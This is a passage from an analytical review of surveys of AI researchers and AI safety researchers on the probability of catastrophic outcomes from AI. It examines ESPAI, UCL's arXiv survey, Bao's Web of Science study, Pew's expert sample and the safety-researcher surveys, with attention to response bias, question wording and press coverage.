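| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group give an outcome a probability above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, so it cannot be 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes are inconsistent too, because a median of 15% means that at least half the group, not 41%, answered 15% or higher.

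The 71% also conflicts with the overall result. In the whole sample, 38% of 2,704 people, or about 1,028, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The two groups in the table would account for 211 and 790 of them. That would leave only 27 among the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. Their share would be less than 3%, compared with 34% and 71% in the groups on either side.

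The results are consistent if the two figures in the right-hand column were swapped by mistake and "more than 10%" means "at least 10%". In that case, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the middle group's share works out to about 37%, between the other two. The paper mixes up the two phrases elsewhere. For example, it says 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance on the question about losing control, which is impossible if the median was exactly 10%.

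The swap is inferred from the published totals and is not the team's own correction, but the 71% is still too doubtful to rely on. The caption's description of people who had thought more as much less optimistic and much more pessimistic is doubtful for the same reason. With the swap corrected, they gave slightly more probability to both extremes.

The answers to the extinction questions do not depend on the faulty table. Their median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that the AI experts least familiar with ideas about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Neither result shows that reflection makes people more worried. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about the subject a lot because they were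 already worried.

### How much bias would overturn the majority

Grace and colleagues conclude that a majority of AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. On the question that everyone received, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people answered k times as often as everyone else, the earlier formula for shares gives:

true share = 0.578 / (0.578 + k × 0.422)

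Concerned researchers made up half of those invited if they answered about 1.37 times as often as others (k = 0.578 / 0.422), and a minority if the ratio was higher. With an overall response rate of 15%, a ratio of 1.37 means that about 17.4% of concerned researchers replied and 12.7% of the rest did.

| How often concerned people answered, relative to others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
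|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often | 67% | 48% |
| Equally often | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 times as often | 50% | 31% |
| Twice as often | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as often | 31% | 17% |

In each column, "concerned" means giving at least the percentage in the heading. The first row allows for bias in the other direction, which could arise, for instance, if worried researchers avoid the subject or distrust surveys about it.

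A ratio of 1.37 is plausible. The team's check found differences of about that size or larger for industry staff, women and highly cited authors. But opinions about extinction should have less influence than those traits on whether someone opens a paid survey about "the future of AI progress". No one has measured the true ratio, but it may well be close to 1.

AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents had discussed the topic a few times at most, so interest in it probably didn't draw many of them to the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety.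 Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if that included the entire 10.3%, removing them would leave (57.8 − 10.3) / 89.7, or 53%, which is still a majority.

The reply deals with enthusiasts better than with sceptics. A researcher who considers talk of extinction absurd may have thought very little about it, declined the survey for that reason, and been ready to answer 0%. AI Impacts accepts that some people refuse because of their views. It mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could be about 10% of non-respondents, but doubts the figure is that high. If all of them would have answered below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 57.8% to about 53%.

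In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't responded. Of the 12 who did, two said it was partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Even two in 12 would be enough to bring the share just below half, though 12 people out of tens of thousands can't establish the true proportion.

The evidence is therefore much better that a substantial minority of researchers give at least a 10% chance than that a majority do. For the true share to be 10% rather than 38%, researchers who give at least that chance would have to be about 5.5 times as likely to respond as the others, and nothing known about the survey makes that plausible.

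Including people who had barely considered the topic makes the sample look more representative, but it also means that many of the answers were quick guesses. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Such answers are useful evidence of attitudes in the field, but much weaker evidence of the size of the risk.

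### Critics and replies

After the 2022 round, a claim spread that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. Sundin rejected it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and criticised Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari over such claims. Sundin also pointed readers to a fact-check of the claim by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

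The claim is misleading in two ways. It says "killing everyone", but the 2022 question with a median of 10%, which was about losing control of AI, also covered severe disempowerment. It also generalizes from the people who responded to all AI researchers. The small sample turned out not to be a problem. Only 162 people answered the question because it was put to a random subset, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 points. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, 51% gave at least 10%.

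Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, received an invitation to the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion.

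The assumption that HLMI exists does not seem to have inflated the results. The three extinction questions do not include it, yet they produced higher averages than the HLMI question, which does. If anything, the assumption should raise the probability, because respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive can no longer lower their estimates for that reason. The format probably matters more, since the HLMI question required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which forced them to consider the good ones too.

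Dietterich's stronger argument is that most respondents are not analyzing risk carefully, and that society should fund research that does. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that large framing effects suggest the forecasts are unreliable. The FAQ offers a narrower defense of the survey, which is that many people had assumed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the answers disprove this even if every number is a guess.

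Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without naming a mechanism. One version of the question does name a broad mechanism, human inability to control AI, and respondents gave probabilities at least as high as for the general version. But that version doesn't describe what the AI could do or when, so two people who both answer 10% may be imagining very different events. Others, including O'Donovan and colleagues, object to asking for probabilities at all. One experiment found that laypeople gave far lower probabilities after seeing examples of rare events.

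Van Erven also feared that such surveys draw attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider extinction a concern, though not at the expense of everything else. The questionnaire also covered everyday harms, and half of respondents rated these before they reached any mention of extinction. But nearly everyone was asked about extinction-level outcomes twice, while only about half were asked about the 11 nearer-term scenarios, so the organisers' priorities affected which risks the survey has the most data on.

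Another complaint is that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and often treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with letting the movement set the agenda. AI Impacts answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder. It also spent roughly $100,000 on payments meant to reduce bias, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted a biased result. Funders may well influence the choice of survey questions, but it is harder to see how they could have influenced the answers, especially since the team posted its questions and anonymised data online.

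Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the list of venues for leaving out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. This is a coverage error if the target population is everyone who does AI research. Adding authors from these conferences would probably have changed the medians little, because they would have been a small part of a list of 20,000, but they might have had informed views on discrimination and other present harms.

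Margaret Mitchell also ignored her invitation because she does not usually respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people with less email. The check on non-respondents supports her suspicion about who took part, since highly cited authors were underrepresented. It does not show that this changed the results, since the highly cited authors who did respond gave similar answers to everyone else.

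### A similar sample with a lower median

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and they reported the forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They invited 2,652 people, and 524 (20%) took part. Grace and colleagues cite the survey's medians for the same five outcomes that their own survey covered.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ESPAI, 2023 |
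|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% |

The choice of conferences can't explain the difference in the last row, because the 2022 round of ESPAI drew on the same two conferences and still had a median of 5%.

The survey's date explains part of the pattern. ESPAI's median for extremely good outcomes was 20% in 2016 and 10% in 2022, so the 20% that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 fits a gradual loss of optimism. But ESPAI's median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% both before and after 2019, so timing alone could explain Zhang and colleagues' 2% only if concern dropped and then recovered.

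Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. A median of 2% means that no more than half of the respondents gave 5% or higher, compared with 57.8% in ESPAI in 2023. If all 524 people answered the question, that gap of at least 7.8 points is more than three times its standard error.

The remaining possible explanations are who answered and what exactly they were asked. Two teams with different invitations may attract somewhat different people from the same list, and the 1.37 calculation shows that a mild difference is enough to shift the median. If ESPAI's respondents were too concerned by that much, correcting for this would also bring its median below 5%. The higher response rate in 2019 slightly favours the lower figure, but the 2016 round of ESPAI also had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round, and its median was 5%. The definition of HLMI could matter as well, because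 respondents who picture a less capable machine would probably consider it less dangerous.

A small difference in opinion can produce the gap between 2% and 5%. People's answers cluster at a few round numbers when the probabilities are low, so the median tends to jump from one to the next. If only 8 in every 100 ESPAI respondents had answered 2% instead of 5%, the survey's best-known result, a median of 5%, would have been lower.

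## Surveys of authors across the whole field: arXiv, Web of Science and Pew's expert sample

The six venues in the 2023 round of ESPAI had about 21,800 authors in a single year. A team at University College London (UCL) found 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv over about four years, including many who may never have published at a leading conference. Three surveys between 2022 and 2024 tried to reach this wider population. The UCL team wrote to arXiv authors, Luye Bao of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote to authors in the Web of Science database of published research, and the Pew Research Center wrote to authors and speakers at 21 academic, business and policy conferences.

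None of the three surveys asked for the probability of extinction, so UCL's finding that only 3% worried most about existential risk contradicts ESPAI much less than it seems to. Where the surveys asked about similar topics, such as misinformation, respondents gave similar answers.

### The arXiv sample

O'Donovan and colleagues started with 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They picked 99,516 of the authors at random and emailed them in June 2024. They sent two reminders, did not pay participants, and closed the survey after a month.

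The list isn't filtered by peer review, so it includes people whose work the leading conferences rejected or who never submitted any. It also covers four years instead of one, so it includes people who wrote one AI paper in 2020 and then moved on. Among respondents, 75% said their job mostly involved AI, 20% said "somewhat" and 5% said "slightly", while 32 people said "not at all". This breadth suits a survey about how scientists who use AI see its place in society, but it is less suited to finding out what people who build the most advanced systems expect from them.

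Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. China produces far more AI research than the United Kingdom, so British researchers were probably overrepresented, perhaps because they recognised the university. The English-only questionnaire probably also reduced responses from China. The imbalance could have made the sample slightly less worried about extinction than the field as a whole, since ESPAI respondents with a first degree from Asia gave extinction a higher median probability than others did.

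AI Impacts objects that the UCL team was not transparent about how it selected its own survey population. The objection is only partly fair, because the paper lists the categories and dates, and the team drew the names at random. But 43,325 papers is fewer than 900 a month, which seems low for four of arXiv's busiest categories, and the paper does not explain how the team got that number.

### Response rates on the same basis

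AI Impacts compares the 15% response rate of its own survey, ESPAI, with 4% for UCL's, but the two rates are calculated differently. The 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question and excludes failed emails from the total, while the 4% counts only people whose answers UCL analysed and includes every address in the total. A fairer comparison would divide the same kind of count by all the emails sent, which was 99,516 for UCL and 20,066 for ESPAI.

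| Who counts as having responded | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| Everyone who reached the end | 5.3% | about 13% |
| Everyone included in the analysis | 4.3% | 13.8% |

ESPAI's rate was therefore two to three times as high as UCL's, rather than nearly four times. Some gap is unsurprising, because ESPAI paid $50 and sent more reminders. AI Impacts also cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which response rates tended to be lower when more people were invited, with an expected rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. UCL's list was almost five times that long.

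AI Impacts also complains that UCL excluded 20% of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, and consent has no obvious connection with opinions about AI. It is odd that 1,058 people would finish a survey without consenting to it, but excluding them probably changed little. Even if they were twice as likely as the others to name existential risk, including them would have raised the share of respondents who named it from 3.4% to about 4.1%.

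The more serious objection is that the UCL team did not measure non-response bias. It sent reminders to try to reduce the bias but, unlike AI Impacts, did not compare respondents with non-respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

The bias would have to be very large to explain this result, though. If 10% of the people invited would have named existential risk, they must have responded at less than a third of everyone else's rate to make up only 3.4% of respondents. If AI safety researchers are especially keen to respond, as AI Impacts believes, 3.4% is too high.

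### How the team coded the answers

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 wrote a response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried software that sorts text into topics, found it unhelpful, and read the responses instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories, including one for responses that did not address the question, and assigned each response to up to three of them.

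Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper gives no figure for how often two people coding separately would have agreed.

The percentages in the published table add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes. The 3.4% is therefore the share of answers that mentioned existential risk, including some that also mentioned something else. Existential risk ranked 16th in the table. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

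Several other categories cover worries that overlap with existential risk.

| Category | Share of answers | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under control) | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% | 74 |
| Safety (unspecified fears that AI is unsafe) | 1.6% | 59 |
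| Disempowerment (loss of human agency or meaning) | 1.0% | 37 |

ESPAI's extinction questions also covered severe disempowerment, and one was specifically about losing control of AI. An answer about "eventual disempowerment of humans" described much the same danger, but the UCL team counted it under disempowerment. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment together account for at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may have had more than one of these codes. Adding advanced AI and safety raises the maximum to 12%.

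These totals are upper limits on the number of people thinking of a catastrophe. The paper's example for alignment and control is making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it is aligned with human interests, which could include decisions at a bank or a hospital. But some people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of weapons that could kill millions. Karanam notes that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case.

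How rare each worry looks depends partly on how finely the answers were divided. O’Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into a cluster that covered nearly 25% of answers, but they kept the categories about losing control separate. Combined, those might have reached about 8%, close to the share for misinformation. That would still be a small minority, but reporting that 8% worry most about losing control of AI gives a rather different impression from reporting that 3% worry most about existential risk.

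### A greatest worry and a probability

UCL's 3% is compatible with Grace and colleagues' finding that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Someone who can name only one or two greatest worries may leave out extinction even if they give it a 10% chance.

The median probability that researchers give extinction can't be calculated from the share who name it as their greatest worry, or vice versa. Suppose that 100 researchers each give extinction a 10% chance and are almost certain that AI will flood elections with false information. Their median probability of extinction is 10%, but when asked what worries them most, all 100 may answer misinformation and none extinction. Conversely, someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance may still name it as their greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad.

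A poll of the American public shows the same pattern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but the university's Brian O'Neill said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Many of the 73% would presumably have named misuse if asked for their greatest worry. AI Impacts similarly accepts that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues than about extinction.

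The difference between the UCL and ESPAI samples can explain only a little of the gap between 3% and 38%. UCL's sample included people on the edges of the field, but even if everyone who named existential risk came from the 75% whose jobs mostly involve AI, the share in that group would be only 4.5%. Beliefs about AGI made more difference, but even among those who thought it was inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk, compared with 1% of those who did not.

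The two samples also gave similar results when the questions were more alike. UCL asked respondents to tick possible negative effects of AI from a list, and 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, the highest share for any item, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The spread of false information was also the most widespread concern in ESPAI, though the question was worded differently.

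Asking the same people both questions would directly test this explanation, which implies that researchers who give extinction a 10% chance usually name something else as their greatest worry.

### The case for an open question

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other ways. An open question also avoids suggesting an answer. Someone who has never considered extinction may write 5% when a survey asks about it, but is unlikely to bring it up unprompted.

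Open questions are worth asking as well as probability questions, because respondents raised concerns that AI Impacts' 11 scenarios might not have brought out, such as hype (5.1%), poor public understanding of AI (5.4%) and the loss of skills (2.3%). But an open question that asks for one worry cannot show how many people share a concern. Only 4.0% named privacy, although 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent when it was on a list. The 3% who named extinction could similarly understate how many respondents are concerned about it.

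The UCL team draws some conclusions that its data don't support well. It infers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey neither defined AGI nor gave a date. The team also concludes that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it, in line with the idea that "distance lends enchantment". But when asked what data companies may use for training, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Researchers were also much more positive about AI's benefits than the public.

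Some of the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance. For example, 9% of people in companies named jobs, compared with 7% of people in universities. Comparing about 50 categories across five characteristics takes about 250 tests, and about 12 of those would pass the team's significance threshold of 0.05 even if there were no real differences.

Like AI Impacts, the UCL team had interests that influenced what it asked. Its survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded project, and the team wanted to know what researchers thought about public involvement (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Visions, values, voices*, 2025). The questions the two teams chose probably affected the headlines more than any bias in who replied.

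### The 3% figure in the press

After ESPAI's 2023 results came out, Scientific American observed that the headlines all reported, in varying words, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headline of an April 2026 Intelligibberish blog post, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, suggested nearly the opposite. The post quotes UCL's question correctly, but its headline changes "worry most" to "worry". The 3% excludes anyone who worries about extinction but worries more about jobs.

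The post also describes the respondents as the people building the systems. Some were, but 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and companies build most of the leading models.

Karanam's article has a similar problem, since its full title asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not". In the text, Karanam is more careful, writing that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story" because a larger group wrote about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Karanam also reports that about the same share named existential risk in universities and companies, and takes this as a sign that the idea has spread beyond a Silicon Valley niche.

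Headlines in 2026 also made the result look newer than it was. Respondents answered in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew pointed out. The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 suggested that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Nobody knows what share of UCL's respondents would name existential risk now.

### Authors in Web of Science

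In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) defined the field by search terms instead of venues or arXiv categories. The terms came from a standard AI textbook and an earlier study of AI journals, and Bao checked samples of 25 papers to see whether each term found AI research. The search returned 405,131 papers from 2010 to 2020. From these, Bao took the corresponding authors (the people named as contacts for each paper) who worked at US institutions.

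Bao's invitation reached 29,655 people in March and April 2022, and another 6,178 emails failed. Of the people reached, 2,352 completed at least 80% of the survey, which Bao reports as a response rate of 8%. O’Donovan and colleagues say their 7.6% is in line with this and infer that inviting all authors, instead of only corresponding authors, made little difference. But their figure includes everyone who started the survey. Dividing completed surveys by all emails sent gives 6.6% for Bao and 5.3% for UCL, so corresponding authors may have been slightly more willing to answer.

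Bao's sample was older and more varied than those of the conference surveys. The average age was 45, and only 8% were graduate students. Just under half worked in computer and information science, and many of the rest were in engineering, medicine or biology. The search terms also caused some coverage error, with 5% of respondents saying their work had nothing to do with AI. Bao removed them and people from the arts and humanities, which left 2,199 respondents.

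Bao looked for non-response bias by comparing people who answered the first email with those who answered only after reminders, and found no significant differences in age, gender or job title. This check relies on late respondents resembling people who never respond, an assumption that other researchers have tested with mixed results. It covered respondents' characteristics and news habits but not their views on risk.

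Respondents rated the likelihood of ten consequences of AI from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The list did not include extinction or loss of control. Bao compared the averages with those from a 2020 survey of the US public.

| Consequence of AI | Scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Improves people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthens the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Gives some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
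| Displaces workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threatens personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsens inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The scientists expected much greater benefits than the public did, but the two groups rated these risks about the same. Averages can hide how individuals combine their views of benefits and risks, so Bao used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results of a later analysis of the survey, which Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025.

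| Group of scientists | Dissertation, 2022 | Journal article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 41% | 40.9% |
| Positive: high benefits, lower risks | 23% | 20.6% |
| Sceptical: high risks, lower benefits | 21% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous: middling on both | 9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent: low on both | 6% | 0.2% |

Both analyses used the same survey, yet the share of sceptics more than halved and the ambiguous group tripled. Bao had suggested analysing scientists and the public together in future, and the article may have done so. The size of the sceptical group therefore reflects the statistical model as much as scientists' views. The ambivalent group is a firmer result, because it was the largest in both analyses and stayed almost the same size. Two in five scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, so a survey that classified people only as optimists or pessimists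 would misrepresent many of them.

The dissertation also tested whether scientists' characteristics predicted how risky they thought AI was, which helps to show how much the choice of sample matters. More liberal scientists and those who followed political news closely saw greater risks, while older scientists saw smaller ones. All the characteristics, together with scientists' views of AI's benefits, explained only about 10% of the variation. Research field and collaboration with other disciplines added less than one percentage point to that.

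Life scientists, for instance, rated the risks only 0.16 points lower on the seven-point scale than otherwise similar computer scientists, so replacing every computer scientist in the sample with a life scientist would barely change the average. Respondents' field seems to matter little for risks such as job losses and inequality, though it might matter more for extinction, which few life scientists have professional reasons to think about.

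### Pew's sample of American experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts. Pew drew its experts from people living in the United States who had published or presented at any of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included NeurIPS and AAAI's conference, which ESPAI also covered, and the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, which ESPAI did not cover. About half were trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and others dealt with government and law. Pew also included NeurIPS groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI.

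Although the sample included trade events, only 21% of respondents worked for private companies, while 66% worked at universities or colleges and 40% were students. This is probably because large academic conferences publish thousands of authors' names, while a trade event lists only its speakers. Adding small conferences makes the sources more varied, but the largest conferences still supply most of the names. McClain and colleagues do not report how many respondents came from each conference.

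Pew identified 8,377 people and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The first 600 invitations, sent in August 2024, offered no payment and produced very few responses. Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more, and offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people as a test. It then offered the card to everyone.

About 13% of the people Pew emailed completed the survey, almost the same share as in ESPAI. Both surveys paid respondents, while the unpaid surveys by Bao and UCL had completion rates of 5% to 7%. Payment probably explains a good part of the gap, since Pew and AI Impacts both tested it on random groups before deciding to pay everyone, though the surveys differed in other ways too.

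Emphasising the topic, which AI Impacts avoided, may attract people who already have strong feelings about it. Pew did not weight its results because there are no reliable statistics on the makeup of the AI workforce, and it warned that the results represent only the people who answered. The stated margin of error of 3.1 points accounts for chance but not for non-response.

The experts' answers differed greatly by gender. 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 58% of men but 30% of women said AI would someday reach a point where they would trust it with important decisions. ESPAI also found differences between men and women, but women in that survey expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

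Even so, the proportion of women in a sample has a limited effect on its overall result. Men made up 74% of Pew's respondents and women 21%. If women had made up 10%, roughly their share in ESPAI, about 60% of respondents would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have.

University and company experts differed most on questions about companies. Of the university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the company experts. The gap was smaller on AI's overall effect, which 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts expected to be positive. A sample dominated by academics will therefore make experts look much more distrustful of AI companies, but only slightly more pessimistic about AI.

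### Experts and the public

Pew's comparison with the public is more reliable than Bao's or UCL's. Pew asked 5,410 US adults the same questions in August 2024, just before it surveyed most of the experts. Bao's two surveys were two years apart, and UCL compared researchers around the world in 2024 with the British public in 2023.

| Answer | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
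| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

All three surveys found that experts were much more positive than the public about AI's benefits. In UCL's survey, fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The three teams found their experts in very different ways, so the choice of list is unlikely to explain this result. Demographic differences can't explain most of the gap in Pew's survey either. Even among Asian adults, the most positive group in its public sample, only 31% expected AI to have a good effect on the country.

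The results on risk are more mixed. Experts and the public were about equally concerned about false information and bias, and UCL found that both groups' top three concerns were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But Pew's experts were less worried than the public about jobs and about major harm to humans.

Pew's question about major harm is the closest to what ESPAI measures, but it differs in meaning and time frame. "Major harm to humans" could mean extinction, a series of fatal accidents or mass unemployment, and Pew asked only about the next 20 years. Of the experts, 20% called such harm extremely or very likely, 46% called it unlikely, and nearly all of the remaining third must have chosen "somewhat likely". A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might well tick "unlikely", so the 46% may include people who would count as concerned in ESPAI.

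## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety have thought more than almost anyone else about whether AI could destroy humanity. In three surveys between 2020 and 2026, their median estimates of the probability of a catastrophe on that scale ranged from 10% to 30%, compared with 5% among published AI researchers in 2023. But many of them entered the field because they already thought the risk was high, so their answers may reflect that earlier belief as much as what they learned afterwards.

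Philosophy has a similar problem. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, and most other philosophers don't. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers also have more reason to choose the subject.

Safety researchers may give high estimates of risk because the arguments for worrying are better than they look from outside. If so, other AI researchers would become more worried after studying them. But safety researchers may also have chosen the field because they were already worried, in which case other researchers could read the same material and stay unconvinced. People who study the arguments and reject them may also leave for other work, so a survey of the field would miss them.

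A single survey can't distinguish between these interpretations, because both predict the same high average. There is a little evidence of two more useful kinds, on what people believed before they entered the field and on how researchers who did not seek out the arguments respond when exposed to them.

It is also unclear whom such a survey should represent. In a discussion of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, one commenter doubts that a "representative sample" of the AI safety community makes sense. The term could mean a random draw from everyone who has done any safety work, or a sample weighted towards influential people or people whose judgement the surveyor respects.

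### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them (38%) replied. Bensinger wrote to MIRI's research team and to some people who had recently left OpenAI. The survey also went to five other organisations: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. A representative at each passed it on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. The total of 117 is partly guesswork. At OpenAI, for instance, the link went to a chat channel with 85 members, with a request that only people who fitted the description reply.

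Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was too little technical research on AI safety. In the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The mean answer was about 30% for the first question and about 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

These questions cover more than extinction, because humanity could survive and still fall far short of its potential. One respondent found the wording confusing, since a wonderful future might still be drastically worse than the best possible one. Another answered 50% to the second question but said that under a narrower reading the answer would be about 15%. The results therefore can't be compared directly with ESPAI's 5%, and some of the difference must come from the wording.

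MIRI's staff gave much higher answers to the second question than anyone else.

| Employer | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another named organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| Not stated | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All | 44 | 40% | 30% |

Without the five people who said they worked at MIRI, the overall mean would have been 35%. Some of the 17 who named no employer may have worked there too. If about a third of them did, and they answered as their MIRI colleagues had, that would fully explain why the mean for those 17 was higher than 28%. The mean for everyone outside MIRI was therefore probably between 28% and 35%.

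Differences in knowledge do not easily explain the gap between MIRI and the rest. Everyone on the list worked on the subject and presumably knew the main arguments, yet individual answers to the second question ranged from 2% to 96%. People may have joined MIRI because they shared its pessimism, or working there may have made them more pessimistic.

Bensinger had also wrongly predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the first question. Only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five did so, or 58%. Others guessed too low. One person who registered forecasts before the results came out expected a median of 6% on the first question, less than a third of the actual figure.

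Bensinger warned that some respondents might have been influenced by knowing that the surveyor considered the risk high, or by a recent forum discussion that had prompted the survey. Nobody has measured the size of any such effect.

### A different list and a lower median

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran another survey of safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published it in 2021. As of May 2023, these were the only two surveys of such experts that AI Impacts knew of.

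Astral Codex Ten describes the respondents to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey as people who were already concerned about AI and had dedicated their careers to the problem. It reports that the median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10%, and that answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The mean was 23% because a minority gave very high answers.

| | Bensinger | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
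|---|---|---|
| Replies | 44 of about 117 (38%) | 75 of 135 (56%) |
| On both lists | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy | The same four |
| On one list only | OpenAI, former OpenAI staff, DeepMind | Eight other organisations, such as Mila and the Partnership on AI, and independent researchers |
| Filter | Researches long-term AI topics, or has done a lot of such work | Has taken time to form a view on existential risk from AI |
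| MIRI staff among those naming an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Mean and median | 40% and 30% | 23% and 10% |

The figures for Bensinger's survey are from the second question. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's question was broader in one respect, because it also counted catastrophes caused by misuse of AI or by wars that AI had made worse. Other things being equal, their respondents should have given higher probabilities, but they gave much lower ones.

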